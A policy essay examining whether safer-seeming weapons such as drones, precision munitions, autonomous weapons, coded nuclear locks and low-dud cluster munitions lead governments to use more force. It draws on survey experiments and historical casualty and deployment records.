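Risk compensation on roads and racetracks is usually partial, and sometimes too small for researchers to detect. Peltzman's 1975 study and the 2006 study of airbags and antilock brakes are the main ones that found complete or nearly complete compensation, and later researchers overturned Peltzman's result. None of the road or racing studies described here established that a safeguard increased total deaths or injuries.

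The lasting effect of seat-belt laws on deaths counts against the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of "risk homeostasis", which holds that people aim for a fixed level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. Aranguren and colleagues, who studied face masks, treat this theory as separate from risk compensation, since people can offset some of a safeguard's benefit by taking more risk without aiming for a fixed level.

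### Who bears the harm

Drivers have a strong reason to limit their risk compensation because they are in the car. A speed that endangers a pedestrian usually endangers the driver too, so drivers' concern for their own safety also helps protect other people. Police officers also bear some of the harm when an encounter turns violent. A government that strikes the wrong house abroad suffers no comparable injury, which adds moral hazard to any risk compensation.

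Drivers also tend to learn about their errors sooner than governments do. A driver who overestimates the brakes may find out at the next junction. A government may never investigate a strike, or may record dead civilians as fighters, in which case voters and allies do not learn of the error either.

Few drivers would make twice as many journeys because their car had better brakes, but a government can double or triple its strikes within weeks if it has the weapons and targets. Risk compensation could therefore be greater in war than the partial compensation found on the road.

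Risk compensation may be weaker in military operations than on the road. A driver can speed up without anyone's permission, but a strike may require the agreement of lawyers, commanders and ministers, any of whom can refuse.

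## Experiments on public support and crisis decisions

A government may call off a strike if it expects voters to object. Researchers can test whether a safer-looking weapon weakens that objection. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign each participant one of several versions of a news story that differ in one detail, such as the weapon. If support for an attack differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference. The oldest such experiments relevant to military AI are about armed drones, which critics also accused of making force too easy to use.

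### The moral hazard argument

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps argue that drones create a moral hazard. Governments hesitate to send soldiers into combat because citizens dislike losing them. A drone pilot may sit thousands of miles from the battlefield, so the government no longer has to fear such losses, but people on the ground are in as much danger as before. Kaag and Kreps therefore expect governments to use force more often and with less reason. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) call moral hazard probably the most pervasive moral criticism of drone warfare. They add that critics had largely borrowed the idea from other fields without testing it on drones.

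In a New York Times post quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, Kaag and Kreps also worried that accuracy might make policymakers "lax in their moral decision-making about who exactly should be targeted". A missile can hit an exact spot even when the definition of "terrorist" or "enemy combatant" is vague.

The worry about accuracy resembles risk compensation more than moral hazard, and it is more relevant to the debate on AI safeguards. An experiment that varies only the danger to the pilot therefore provides little evidence about safeguards.

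### Drones, piloted aircraft and ground troops

In their first news-story experiment, Walsh and Schulzke told participants that al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them with drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers. The drone version added that no American personnel would be at risk. The aircraft version said the militants probably had no weapons that could reach the planes. The researchers chose Yemen because few Americans knew much about it, so participants' answers would depend on the story. They ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again on 1,202 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs.

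Many people in all three groups supported the attack. Those who read about paratroopers were less enthusiastic. In the representative sample, their odds of giving the strongest approval were 28 per cent lower than those of people who read about drones. Support for drones and piloted aircraft did not differ significantly, perhaps because American pilots had faced little danger in recent wars.

Participants expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they saw no difference between the weapons in how likely they were to succeed or to kill civilians. They seem to have preferred drones to troops because drones protected Americans, not because they thought drones were safer for Yemenis.

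A larger experiment combined the three types of attack with four missions: killing terrorists, stopping missile attacks on oil tankers, defending a friendly government against rebels, and stopping an army from committing atrocities. About 300 people read each of the 12 resulting stories. People were 15 to 20 per cent less likely to support an attack by ground troops than one by drones in every mission except killing terrorists, where the gap was about half as large. Support depended more on the mission than on the type of attack, since sending troops against terrorists was more popular than sending drones for any other purpose.

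Between 20 and 40 per cent of participants rejected drone attacks even though no American would be in danger. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones increase support for force only moderately. But even a moderate increase can determine whether a government acts when opinion is closely divided. If 45 per cent of voters would support a ground attack and 55 per cent a drone attack, a government that insists on majority support will act only if it has drones, whereas at 65 and 75 per cent it would have a majority with either weapon.

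### Testing for moral hazard

Walsh and Schulzke tested the moral hazard argument more directly with a story about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. The attack again involved drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. In half the versions, the US secretary of defense called the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work. In the other half, the secretary called it difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. The researchers reasoned that if drones create a moral hazard, people who read about a drone attack should care little about alternatives, because the attack puts no American at risk.

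Across all three types of attack, people were 10 to 20 per cent less likely to support the planned attack when they knew of a good alternative. The drop was similar for drones and ground troops. Participants did not treat drones as a reason to attack when something else would work.

This is good evidence against a strong version of Kaag and Kreps's argument, in which people stop looking for alternatives once their own soldiers are safe. It is weaker evidence against a milder version. The alternatives in the story were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops and flying in more Iraqi troops, so participants were deciding whether Americans should do the fighting, not whether anyone should. A drone could also make every attack somewhat more popular without making people less responsive to alternatives.

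A later replication, McDonald and Walsh's *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), cast doubt on whether drones increase support at all. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would face unusual danger, so someone who reads about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from someone who reads about paratroopers. The difference in support may come from the imagined conflict. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh led participants to believe that the weather had decided whether drones or ground troops were used. In three experiments, support did not differ between the two.

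Walsh worked on both projects, so the doubt comes from one of the original researchers. The earlier gap may still describe how people react to real announcements, because governments do choose drones for strategic reasons and the public can draw conclusions from that choice. But the gap no longer shows that people favour force simply because the weapon spares their soldiers.

### Promises of precision

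People may respond more strongly to a promise that civilians will be safe. *Public Opinion on the Use of Force* (Wakeman, 2012) describes a 2012 experiment in which Walsh asked 1,248 Americans about planned strikes on terrorist camps in Yemen. The basic story promised a drone strike that would probably succeed, with no American casualties and no civilian deaths. Other versions described a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, or a drone strike that would kill civilians. Support seemed to depend most on civilian deaths. Walsh thought drones could tempt presidents to use force, but that expected civilian deaths might restrain them.

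Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argued that precise weapons make people less tolerant of civilian deaths. The explanation comes from research on how people compare an outcome with what might have been. Olympic silver medallists tend to be less satisfied than bronze medallists, because they think of the gold they missed while bronze medallists think of winning nothing. Similarly, people may blame the wind when an unguided bomb kills a family, but when a guided missile does so after hours of surveillance, they can easily imagine that someone might have called off the attack.

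Walsh and Schulzke describe an experiment from the summer of 2013 that tested how people respond when precision is promised and when it disappoints. Participants read about a planned American attack on insurgent hideouts near civilian homes in Pakistan. Some read about drones with accurate missiles and video surveillance, and were told that only 3 per cent of the people killed in similar strikes in 2012 had been civilians. Others read about equally precise piloted aircraft. Two more groups read about bombs dropped from high altitude, with civilians making up 35 or 50 per cent of past deaths.

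The promise of precision increased support considerably. On a scale from 1 (strong approval) to 4 (strong disapproval), the precise drone averaged 2.36, while the less precise bombing averaged 3.01 and 3.14. The midpoint is 2.5, so the promise moved the average from disapproval to slight approval. Precise piloted aircraft averaged 2.32, almost the same as the drone, so the promised protection of civilians seems to have mattered much more than the absence of a pilot.

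This is the strongest evidence in these drone experiments that a safety claim can weaken a political barrier. The effect on civilian deaths depends heavily on whether the claim is true. If each strike killed the same number of people in total, cutting the civilian share from 35 to 3 per cent would reduce civilian deaths per strike by about 91 per cent. The number of strikes could then grow nearly twelvefold before civilian deaths exceeded their original level. But if the real share stayed at 35 per cent, any increase in strikes would increase civilian deaths. The 3 per cent figure came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimates for 2012, while its range for the whole drone campaign in Pakistan was 11 to 39 per cent.

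All participants then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and also some civilians. Satisfaction with the plan fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among those promised a precise drone strike, but hardly changed among those told to expect many civilian deaths. The drone group also wanted to pay the victims' families more, about $30,000 compared with $25,000 to $30,000 in the less precise groups, but was no more supportive of an apology. People who had read about precise piloted aircraft were also disappointed but did not favour higher payments.

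A government can therefore lose support when it breaks a promise, which gives it some reason not to exaggerate. Walsh and Schulzke advise honest predictions for this reason. But the government loses support only if people find out. In the experiment, the researchers told everyone about the deaths immediately, which a government may not do. The promise also raises support before the strike, while the disappointment comes afterwards. A single experiment cannot show whether disappointed voters would oppose the next strike or accept a new promise.

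Another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments varied a safeguard while keeping the weapon the same. Every participant read about planned drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen. In half the stories, American officials could watch the insurgents' bases closely and were confident they could time the attacks to avoid civilians. In the other half, they could not be sure that everyone they killed would be a fighter. The experiment also varied whether the insurgents threatened the United States or only Yemen, and whether the strikes would violate international law.

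Support fell when officials could not be sure of sparing civilians, and this affected support more than whether the insurgents threatened the United States. A statement that the strikes would violate international law reduced support further, but a statement that they might had no consistent effect. Critics of military AI can take the finding about civilians as evidence that an assurance about their safety helps win public support for a strike. People who believe that safeguards restrain governments can cite the same finding, because it suggests that a government without a credible safeguard loses public support.

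### Autonomous weapons

Polls show widespread opposition to autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf et al., 2023) cites a survey in which about 55 per cent of American adults opposed them, and international polling for Human Rights Watch in which about 61 per cent of respondents did. Respondents to such polls are rarely told what the alternative would be, so some who object may dislike any use of force.

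Rosendorf and colleagues told 999 Americans about a commander in a UN-backed operation against insurgents who could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one, and asked which drone they preferred. Versions of the story differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in whether they explicitly made the military leadership responsible for civilian deaths.

People were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but their preferences shifted quickly towards it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Naming a responsible commander made no detectable difference. A separate test gave limited evidence that concern for human dignity, the idea that no machine should decide to kill a person, increased opposition.

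Human responsibility is one of the Pentagon's five AI principles, but assuring the public of it may raise support less than a low error rate does. Participants may have assumed that a commander would be responsible anyway, and so learned nothing new from the explicit statement.

Participants also had to accept the stated error rate, whereas outside an experiment it comes from a supplier or ministry and may be wrong. If the rate is accurate, people are shifting their preference to the weapon that makes fewer mistakes, as defenders of faster adoption hope. The experiment does not show that people would approve more attacks, because the commander was going to send one of the drones either way.

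In *Mind over Metal*, published in 2026, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this research to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. Sensitivity to error rates is therefore not limited to Americans or to scenarios about terrorism.

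*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans that varied how much a person or a machine controlled a weapon. The level of human control had little effect on trust in the weapon's reliability. But as the machine became more autonomous, people placed less blame on the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. They also felt less interpersonal trust, the kind of trust one has in a person.

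The change in blame could create a moral hazard of its own. An operator who expects less blame has less personal reason to prevent a mistake, unless superiors impose a penalty that the public would not. Requiring human approval might counter this by keeping someone answerable, but it might only provide someone to blame if the operator has no real chance to check what the machine proposes. Zwald and colleagues measured the public's reactions, so their experiments cannot show whether operators behave differently.

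The broadest evidence on human control comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The survey covered six military uses of AI, which combined lethal and non-lethal tasks with three levels of automation, from AI that only supported a decision to AI that acted without human control. People preferred non-lethal uses, and support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

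A ministry can thus expect less resistance if it says that a person stays in control. But people who saw benefits in AI in general were the most supportive of its military uses, followed by those with hawkish views. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some may see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. An assurance of safety may be irrelevant to these people.

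An experiment on rivalry supports this explanation. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, support for autonomous weapons rose when participants learned that rivals or allies were already developing them, even without a promise that the weapons would be safe. News of competition did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit such weapons, so people may want their country to keep up while still favoring limits for all countries.

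### Which experiments varied a safeguard

These studies often appear together as evidence about whether safer weapons increase support for force, but they varied different things.

| Study | What varied | Was it a safeguard? | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Schulzke, Yemen bases and four missions | Drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops | No, mainly danger to the attacker's own forces | An attack |
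| Walsh and Schulzke, Pakistan | Promised precision and the presence of a pilot | Partly: precision came with surveillance and a low civilian share | An attack, before and after its outcome |
| Walsh and Schulzke, monitoring of bases | Whether officials could time strikes to spare civilians | Yes, a procedure | A drone strike |
| McDonald and Walsh | Drones or ground troops, with the weather deciding | No | Military action |
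| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | Error risk and a named responsible commander | Accuracy, and a rule about responsibility | Which of two drones to send |
| Rosendorf and colleagues, four countries | Error risk and type of enemy | Accuracy only | Autonomous weapons |
| Zwald and colleagues | Degree of autonomy | Only in that more autonomy means less human control | Trust and blame, among other things |
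| Jungherr and colleagues | Lethality and human control | Human control, with no claim about how well it works | Six uses of military AI |

None of these studies compares reactions to the same AI system with and without an official assurance. To test this, researchers could describe the same targeting software to all participants and tell half of them that the ministry had certified it. They could then tell some of that half that the software had failed an independent test. If those participants still supported it, the certificate would have influenced them beyond the evidence behind it. Researchers could also ask how many strikes participants would approve, because approval of a single attack would not show whether use would grow past the break-even point.

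### Sending an aircraft and losing one

An uncrewed aircraft can affect escalation in opposite ways. A government may be more willing to send it into danger than a crewed one, but less willing to retaliate if an opponent shoots it down.

Walsh and Schulzke use a theory of bargaining to explain the readiness to send drones. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 20. War is then worth 30 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives the first state between 30 and 70. If drones cut the first state's costs to 5, war is worth 45 to it, and the acceptable range shrinks to between 45 and 70. This leaves less room for a peaceful settlement, though one is still possible.

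Two American losses over Bosnia in 1995 illustrate how drones could affect the decision to retaliate. The pilot Scott O'Grady evaded capture for six days after enemy fire brought down his plane, and his rescue became a major media event. The loss of a Predator drone there in August attracted much less attention. Two incidents cannot establish a rule, but a government under less public pressure should find it easier not to retaliate. The scholars Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whom Walsh and Schulzke cite, expect drones to make major wars less likely by preventing cycles of escalation between states, but to make small wars much easier to start.

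The overall effect depends on how often governments send aircraft, how many they lose and how often a loss leads to retaliation. Suppose a state flies ten crewed missions near a rival's border. If the rival shoots down 2 per cent of the aircraft and half of the losses lead to retaliation, the expected number of retaliations is 0.1. With drones, the state might fly 40 missions. Current drones are generally slower and easier to hit, so suppose it loses 5 per cent of them. Even if only a tenth of these losses lead to retaliation, the expected number doubles to 0.2, because the state loses ten times as many aircraft.

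This restraint also requires someone to decide that a lost machine is not worth a war. *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes the concern that autonomous weapons, by acting at machine speed, reduce armed forces' control and increase the risk of unintended escalation. If two automated forces exchange fire before either government understands what has happened, neither government can choose not to retaliate for the first loss.

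Crisis games, in which officials or officers act as governments in an invented confrontation, can separate the decision to send an aircraft from the decision about how to respond if it is lost. To study the response, researchers can have some teams lose a crewed aircraft and others a drone at the same point in the same crisis. To study how willing teams are to send an aircraft, researchers have to let them choose. If teams show restraint after losing a drone, that does not establish that drones make crises safer, because teams might also send far more drones than crewed aircraft.

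### From voters and players to ministers

Survey participants read one clear story, answer within minutes and bear none of the consequences, while ministers receive conflicting advice and may have to decide again a week later, when they know how the first strike went. Crisis games are closer to what ministers face, but nobody dies if players misjudge an opponent, and a few teams playing once cannot show how often real governments would make the same choice. Most research on attitudes to drones has also focused on the United States, as Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein point out in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (2025).

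The stories also leave out politics. Some political scientists think that voters mostly follow their own party's leaders on questions of war. If so, an assurance about a weapon may influence voters only after those leaders believe it or find it useful to repeat in public. Leaders can also act against public opinion, as George W. Bush did when he continued the unpopular war in Iraq. And if a strike is secret, voters cannot object to it.

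For these reasons, a change in public support may have less effect on ministers than the surveys suggest, but it could also have more. Several studies cited by Walsh and Schulzke conclude that American officials and senior officers overestimate how strongly the public objects to military deaths. An official who believes that voters will not tolerate any military deaths may feel much freer to use a drone than a piloted aircraft, even if voters hardly distinguish between the two.

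The same could happen with AI. A minister who fears losing public consent, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did, might approve a system because its certificate seems to protect against criticism, whether or not voters care about the certificate. Surveys of voters cannot detect this effect, because it depends on what the minister thinks voters want.

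## Earlier weapons presented as safer

Unlike surveys and games, three older cases can show, at least in part, what a real government does once it has a weapon it can call safer. The cases are coded locks on nuclear weapons; precision bombs and armed drones; and cluster munitions with fewer duds. For each, we can ask what officials promised, which objection they were answering, what happened to deployment or use, and whether harm rose or fell.

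### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In December 1957, NATO agreed to store American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The United States was to keep custody of them until its president released them. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least one American custodian stayed with the weapons at all times, while the host country guarded the site. In 1960, members of Congress inspected the bases and found that these controls often existed only in theory. Allied aircraft on "quick reaction alert" already carried American bombs, and some allies could have launched them on their own.

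Chet Holifield, who had led the inspection, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the United States had held only "a token custody". He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and also a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers seized the weapons. The inspectors recommended electronic locks. President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, held back further large shipments, but about 500 warheads were already in place for allied forces.

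The locks became known as permissive action links. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained them in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take this lock, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needs to work. The plugs would go into safes that could destroy their contents. A higher headquarters could keep the numbers and send them with the order to fire, so a rebellious colonel could have a bomb without knowing the number to unlock it.

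Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a single psychotic, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against the psychotic and to deter unauthorised use by troops, but thieves might still find a way around the lock on a stolen weapon. Commanders could also give the American custodian in the field the number that opened the lock, which would return the weapon to its earlier state of readiness and control.

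Warhead shipments to Europe resumed before anyone had fitted the locks. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on 1 May 1962 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told committee members that about 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe, for a total of roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy had given the locks top priority, but Gilpatric said the shipments would not wait for them. The committee did not ask for a delay. The National Security Archive, a research institute that published these files, writes that Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy had stopped the shipments until plans for the locks "were in the works", so a plan was evidently enough for shipments to resume.

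The number of warheads slightly more than tripled, from 500 to 1,580, so the safeguards would have had to cut the risk per warhead by more than two-thirds to keep the total risk of unauthorised use from rising. The locks did not reduce the risk per warhead at all that July, though Gilpatric said the Pentagon had improved protection in other ways. Kennedy had also imposed limits that took effect immediately, such as temporarily withholding nuclear weapons from Turkish strike aircraft.

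The shipments resumed for several reasons, and the locks were probably not the main one. The United States had already encouraged its allies to acquire aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads. Gilpatric conceded that this was "putting the cart before the horse" but said Washington had to honour its commitments. NATO's commander wanted the warheads, and Bundy feared that Europeans would otherwise doubt America's willingness to defend them. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the policy amounted to proliferation even with locks. Kennedy might well have resumed shipments without them, though he would have had a harder time with Congress.

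Senior officers resisted the locks, which suggests that they expected the locks to restrain someone. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (OpEdNews, 2020) describes the Joint Chiefs of Staff as satisfied with existing custody and suspicious of anything that might bypass the chain of command. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, warned at the 1962 hearing that troops could be unable to use their weapons if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield, who had wanted locks against saboteurs and unreliable allies, had a similar worry and complained when the administration extended them to weapons on American ships.

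Wiesner thought a crash programme could fit locks to every weapon assigned to NATO in Europe by August 1964, for about $23 million. But Kristensen (2005) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* that the United States finished locking all its tactical nuclear weapons only at the end of 1976. The stockpile in Europe had peaked five years earlier, at about 7,300. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey fought over Cyprus, soldiers at one base demanded entry while airmen of the same country, inside the fence, tried to keep them out. The American custodians kept control, and crews hurried the bombs from the alert aircraft back into bunkers. That scare helped speed up the installation of the last locks.

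A lock also works only if its code is secret. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a claim by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the code was "00000000" until 1977. The claim illustrates how users could defeat a safeguard, but it is poor evidence about the bombs in Europe because Blair was writing about Minuteman missiles in the United States.

Nobody ever seized or fired one of these nuclear weapons without authority, but that is weak evidence for the locks, because nobody had done so before the locks existed either. The mechanism is better evidence, because a working lock with a secret code prevents unauthorized use however careless or frightened the people nearby may be. The locks do not prevent a nuclear attack that a president orders, and having more warheads near the front may have made such an order more likely.

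### Precision bombs and armed drones

In Walsh and Schulzke's experiment, a promise of precision moved Americans from mild disapproval of an air strike to mild approval. Officials had been making such promises for decades. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon reported that the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets with 80 per cent of its bombs. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) checked the records and in 1997 put the figure between 41 and 60 per cent, which was still very accurate by the standards of earlier wars.

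Armed drones allowed hours of surveillance before a strike and made missions safer for pilots. In June 2011, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said that American counterterrorism strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom that counts drone casualties, soon reported that ten strikes in Pakistan had killed at least 45 civilians during roughly the same period.

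The Bureau recorded 5 American drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007, 38 in 2008 and 128 in 2010, then 27 in 2013 and 3 in 2016. Drones made the campaign possible, but the United States had possessed armed drones since 2001, so the aircraft alone cannot explain the sudden increase. A change in the rules determined the pace of the strikes. In 2008, President George W. Bush gave the CIA more freedom to strike without Pakistan's agreement, and the agency increasingly attacked unidentified people because they behaved like militants.

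The decline had several causes, including Pakistani anger and a shortage of targets. In May 2013, Obama announced that strikes outside declared battlefields would require "near-certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. The Bureau's estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan fell from 89–197 in 2010 to 0–4 in 2013, or from roughly one per strike to almost none. Much of that improvement came before the announcement, but it suggests that how a government chooses its targets matters at least as much as the weapon. The restraint was reversible. After President Trump loosened the rules in 2017, American strikes in Yemen rose from about 40 a year to more than 120.

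Estimates of civilian deaths vary widely. The US director of national intelligence stated in 2016 that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau's range for the same period was 380 to 801. For the whole campaign in Pakistan, the American think tank New America counted 245 to 303 civilian deaths, while the Bureau counted 424 to 969. Those counting use different sources and do not always agree on who was a fighter. Even so, the Bureau's lowest figure for 2009 to 2015 is more than three times the government's highest, so voters who believed the official figure thought h, the harm per use, was much lower than the Bureau's figures imply.

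Whether drones increased total harm depends on what the United States would have done without them. Each of the plausible answers has a real example:

- *No strike.* In 1998 and 1999, officials in the Clinton administration repeatedly decided against firing cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission found that they doubted their intelligence and feared killing bystanders. A drone that can watch a house for hours eases both worries.
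- *A heavier weapon.* In December 2009, before regular drone strikes in Yemen began, the United States attacked a camp at al-Majalah with cruise missiles carrying cluster bomblets. Human Rights Watch put the toll at 14 suspected fighters and 41 civilians.
- *A raid.* American commandos attacked the Yemeni village of Yakla in January 2017. One of them died, and the Bureau reported 25 civilian deaths. But the 2011 raid on bin Laden's house killed only five people, when the alternatives had included flattening the compound with bombs.

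The mix of these alternatives determines whether drones raise or lower the number of civilians killed. Suppose that 100 drone strikes kill one civilian each. If ten of them replaced bombings that would have killed ten civilians each, and the other 90 replaced nothing, drones leave the total unchanged at 100. If only five replaced bombings, drones double the total from 50 to 100. Historians have to estimate this proportion because no archive records the strikes that a president would have ordered without drones.

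Raids or heavy bombs are unlikely to have been the usual alternative to drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010. Pakistan was officially an ally, and replacing that year's 128 drone strikes with raids or bombings would have caused a far greater crisis between the two governments. Without drones, the United States probably would not have carried out most of these attacks. Obama came close to admitting that drones can lead to more attacks when he warned in the same 2013 speech that their precision and secrecy could lead a president to see them as "a cure-all for terrorism".

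Defenders of the drone campaign can argue that without it, someone else might have attacked. Pakistan's army was fighting militants with artillery and jets, and its 2009 offensive in the Swat valley drove some two million people from their homes. If drone strikes made even one such offensive unnecessary, they may have spared many civilians. But the strikes might also have provoked militants and made further offensives more likely. The casualty counts cannot settle whether the strikes spared civilians overall, because they include only the people drones killed.

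### Cluster munitions and the 1 per cent promise

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Civilians may be hurt during the attack, or years later when a bomblet that failed to explode goes off. A lower failure rate reduces only the danger from unexploded bomblets.

In 2008, when more than 100 states were agreeing to ban cluster munitions, the Pentagon offered a technical alternative. After 2018, it would use only those that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Congress set the same limit for exports. In November 2017, the Pentagon adopted a new policy that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions*, "essentially reversed" the old one. In extreme situations, commanders could use weapons that did not meet the standard, and the Pentagon no longer set a deadline for replacing them.

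The promise lasted nine years and lapsed a year before it would have taken full effect. It gave the United States a respectable reason to stay out of the ban on cluster munitions and keep its stockpile. There is little sign that it led to more attacks, since American forces hardly used them in those years.

In July 2023, President Biden agreed to send cluster shells from these stocks to Ukraine. Pentagon official Colin Kahl said that they had a failure rate of 2.35 per cent, more than twice the 2008 limit. Business Insider's *The US says the cluster bombs it's giving Ukraine fail less than 3%...* (2023) compared this figure with a report prepared for Congress, which gave failure rates of 10 to 30 per cent. That range came from past use of such weapons, not from measurements in Ukraine.

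One common type of 155-millimetre cluster shell holds 72 bomblets. The table shows what the competing rates would mean for 10,000 of these shells.

| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Unexploded bomblets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pentagon standard of 2008 | 7,200 |
| 2.35% | Pentagon claim of 2023 | 16,920 |
| 10% | Low end for past use | 72,000 |
| 30% | High end for past use | 216,000 |

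If older shells fail 30 per cent of the time and the new ones fail 2.35 per cent of the time, as claimed, a government could fire almost 13 times as many new shells before leaving more duds behind. If the new shells' real failure rate is 10 per cent, it could fire only three times as many.

Israel's attacks on southern Lebanon in 2006 left almost a million unexploded bomblets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2011). Some were M85s, a modern type with a fuse that was supposed to destroy any dud. Its makers and users had cited failure rates of about 1 per cent or less. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites for *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) and found a rate of around 10 per cent. Such gaps arise because testers often fire at flat, hard ground under controlled conditions, whereas in war bomblets land in mud, on slopes and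 in trees.

Officials could cite the 2.35 per cent figure to answer critics of the transfer, but it probably did not decide the matter. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, Russia was already using cluster munitions, and Biden had to waive the 1 per cent export limit anyway. Ukraine also had a strong reason to limit the danger, since the duds would lie in its own fields, and it promised to record where it fired the shells. The transfer seems to fit the competition view better, in which a government facing a military need goes ahead with or without a convincing safeguard.

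Policy has since moved further from the 2008 promise. The United States had announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress that it planned to deliver nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Mines Action Canada reports that Israel has resumed production under a three-year Pentagon contract and that the United States also plans to resume production.

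Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and that 87 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians. The total was one of the highest for any year on record, but it includes casualties from many countries' weapons, some left over from old wars, so it does not show the effect of the American shells. Cluster munitions also cause casualties during the attacks themselves, not only through the duds left behind. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) describes three Iranian attacks on Israel that killed at least eight people and injured dozens.

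The ban has a better record than the 1 per cent standard. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any member since 2008. However, some of these states might never have used the weapon anyway, and Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it decided it might need the weapon.

### Weighing the cases

| | Coded locks | Precision bombs and drones | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Nobody can fire the weapon without a code | Accurate strikes with few or no civilian deaths | At most 1% duds, later 2.35% |
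| Objection | Weak American control over weapons at allied bases | Civilian deaths, and the risk to American troops | Duds that kill civilians for years |
| Deployment or use | Shipments resumed in 1962; the stockpile grew until 1971 | Strikes in Pakistan rose from 5 in 2007 to 128 in 2010, then fell | The United States kept its stocks and sent shells to Ukraine |
| Harm | Lower risk of unauthorised use per weapon; effect on the risk of war unknown | Fewer deaths than heavier bombing, but probably more than no strike | Field failure rates well above the promise; effect on total casualties unknown |

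Drones are the best historical support for critics of military AI. Officials had hesitated to strike when they feared harming bystanders. Drones eased that fear, and strikes later multiplied in a country where a heavier attack was rarely an option. This does not prove the critics right, because the largest increase followed a change in the rules and nobody knows how much violence the strikes prevented or provoked.

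The nuclear locks are the clearest example of a safeguard that reduced a danger, and they also helped a contested deployment go ahead. Unlike the dud rates and the casualty claims, the locks physically prevented an action, and engineers could test whether they did. Even so, the United States took 14 years to finish a job that Wiesner had expected to take about two.

All three cases are famous because people argued about them, which makes them a biased sample. Historians have little to write about when a safer weapon changes nothing. For example, after a fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal killed 134 sailors in 1967, the US Navy worked on bombs that would be slower to explode in a fire. There is no well-known debate over whether these bombs made presidents readier to attack, probably because they had no such effect.

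Safety claims can also fail to persuade and instead strengthen political opposition, as happened with the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation. The United States proposed it in the 1970s, and supporters said it would do less damage to the towns NATO was defending. Opponents replied that this made nuclear war easier to start. Kristensen writes that the weapon "proved too controversial" for Europe.

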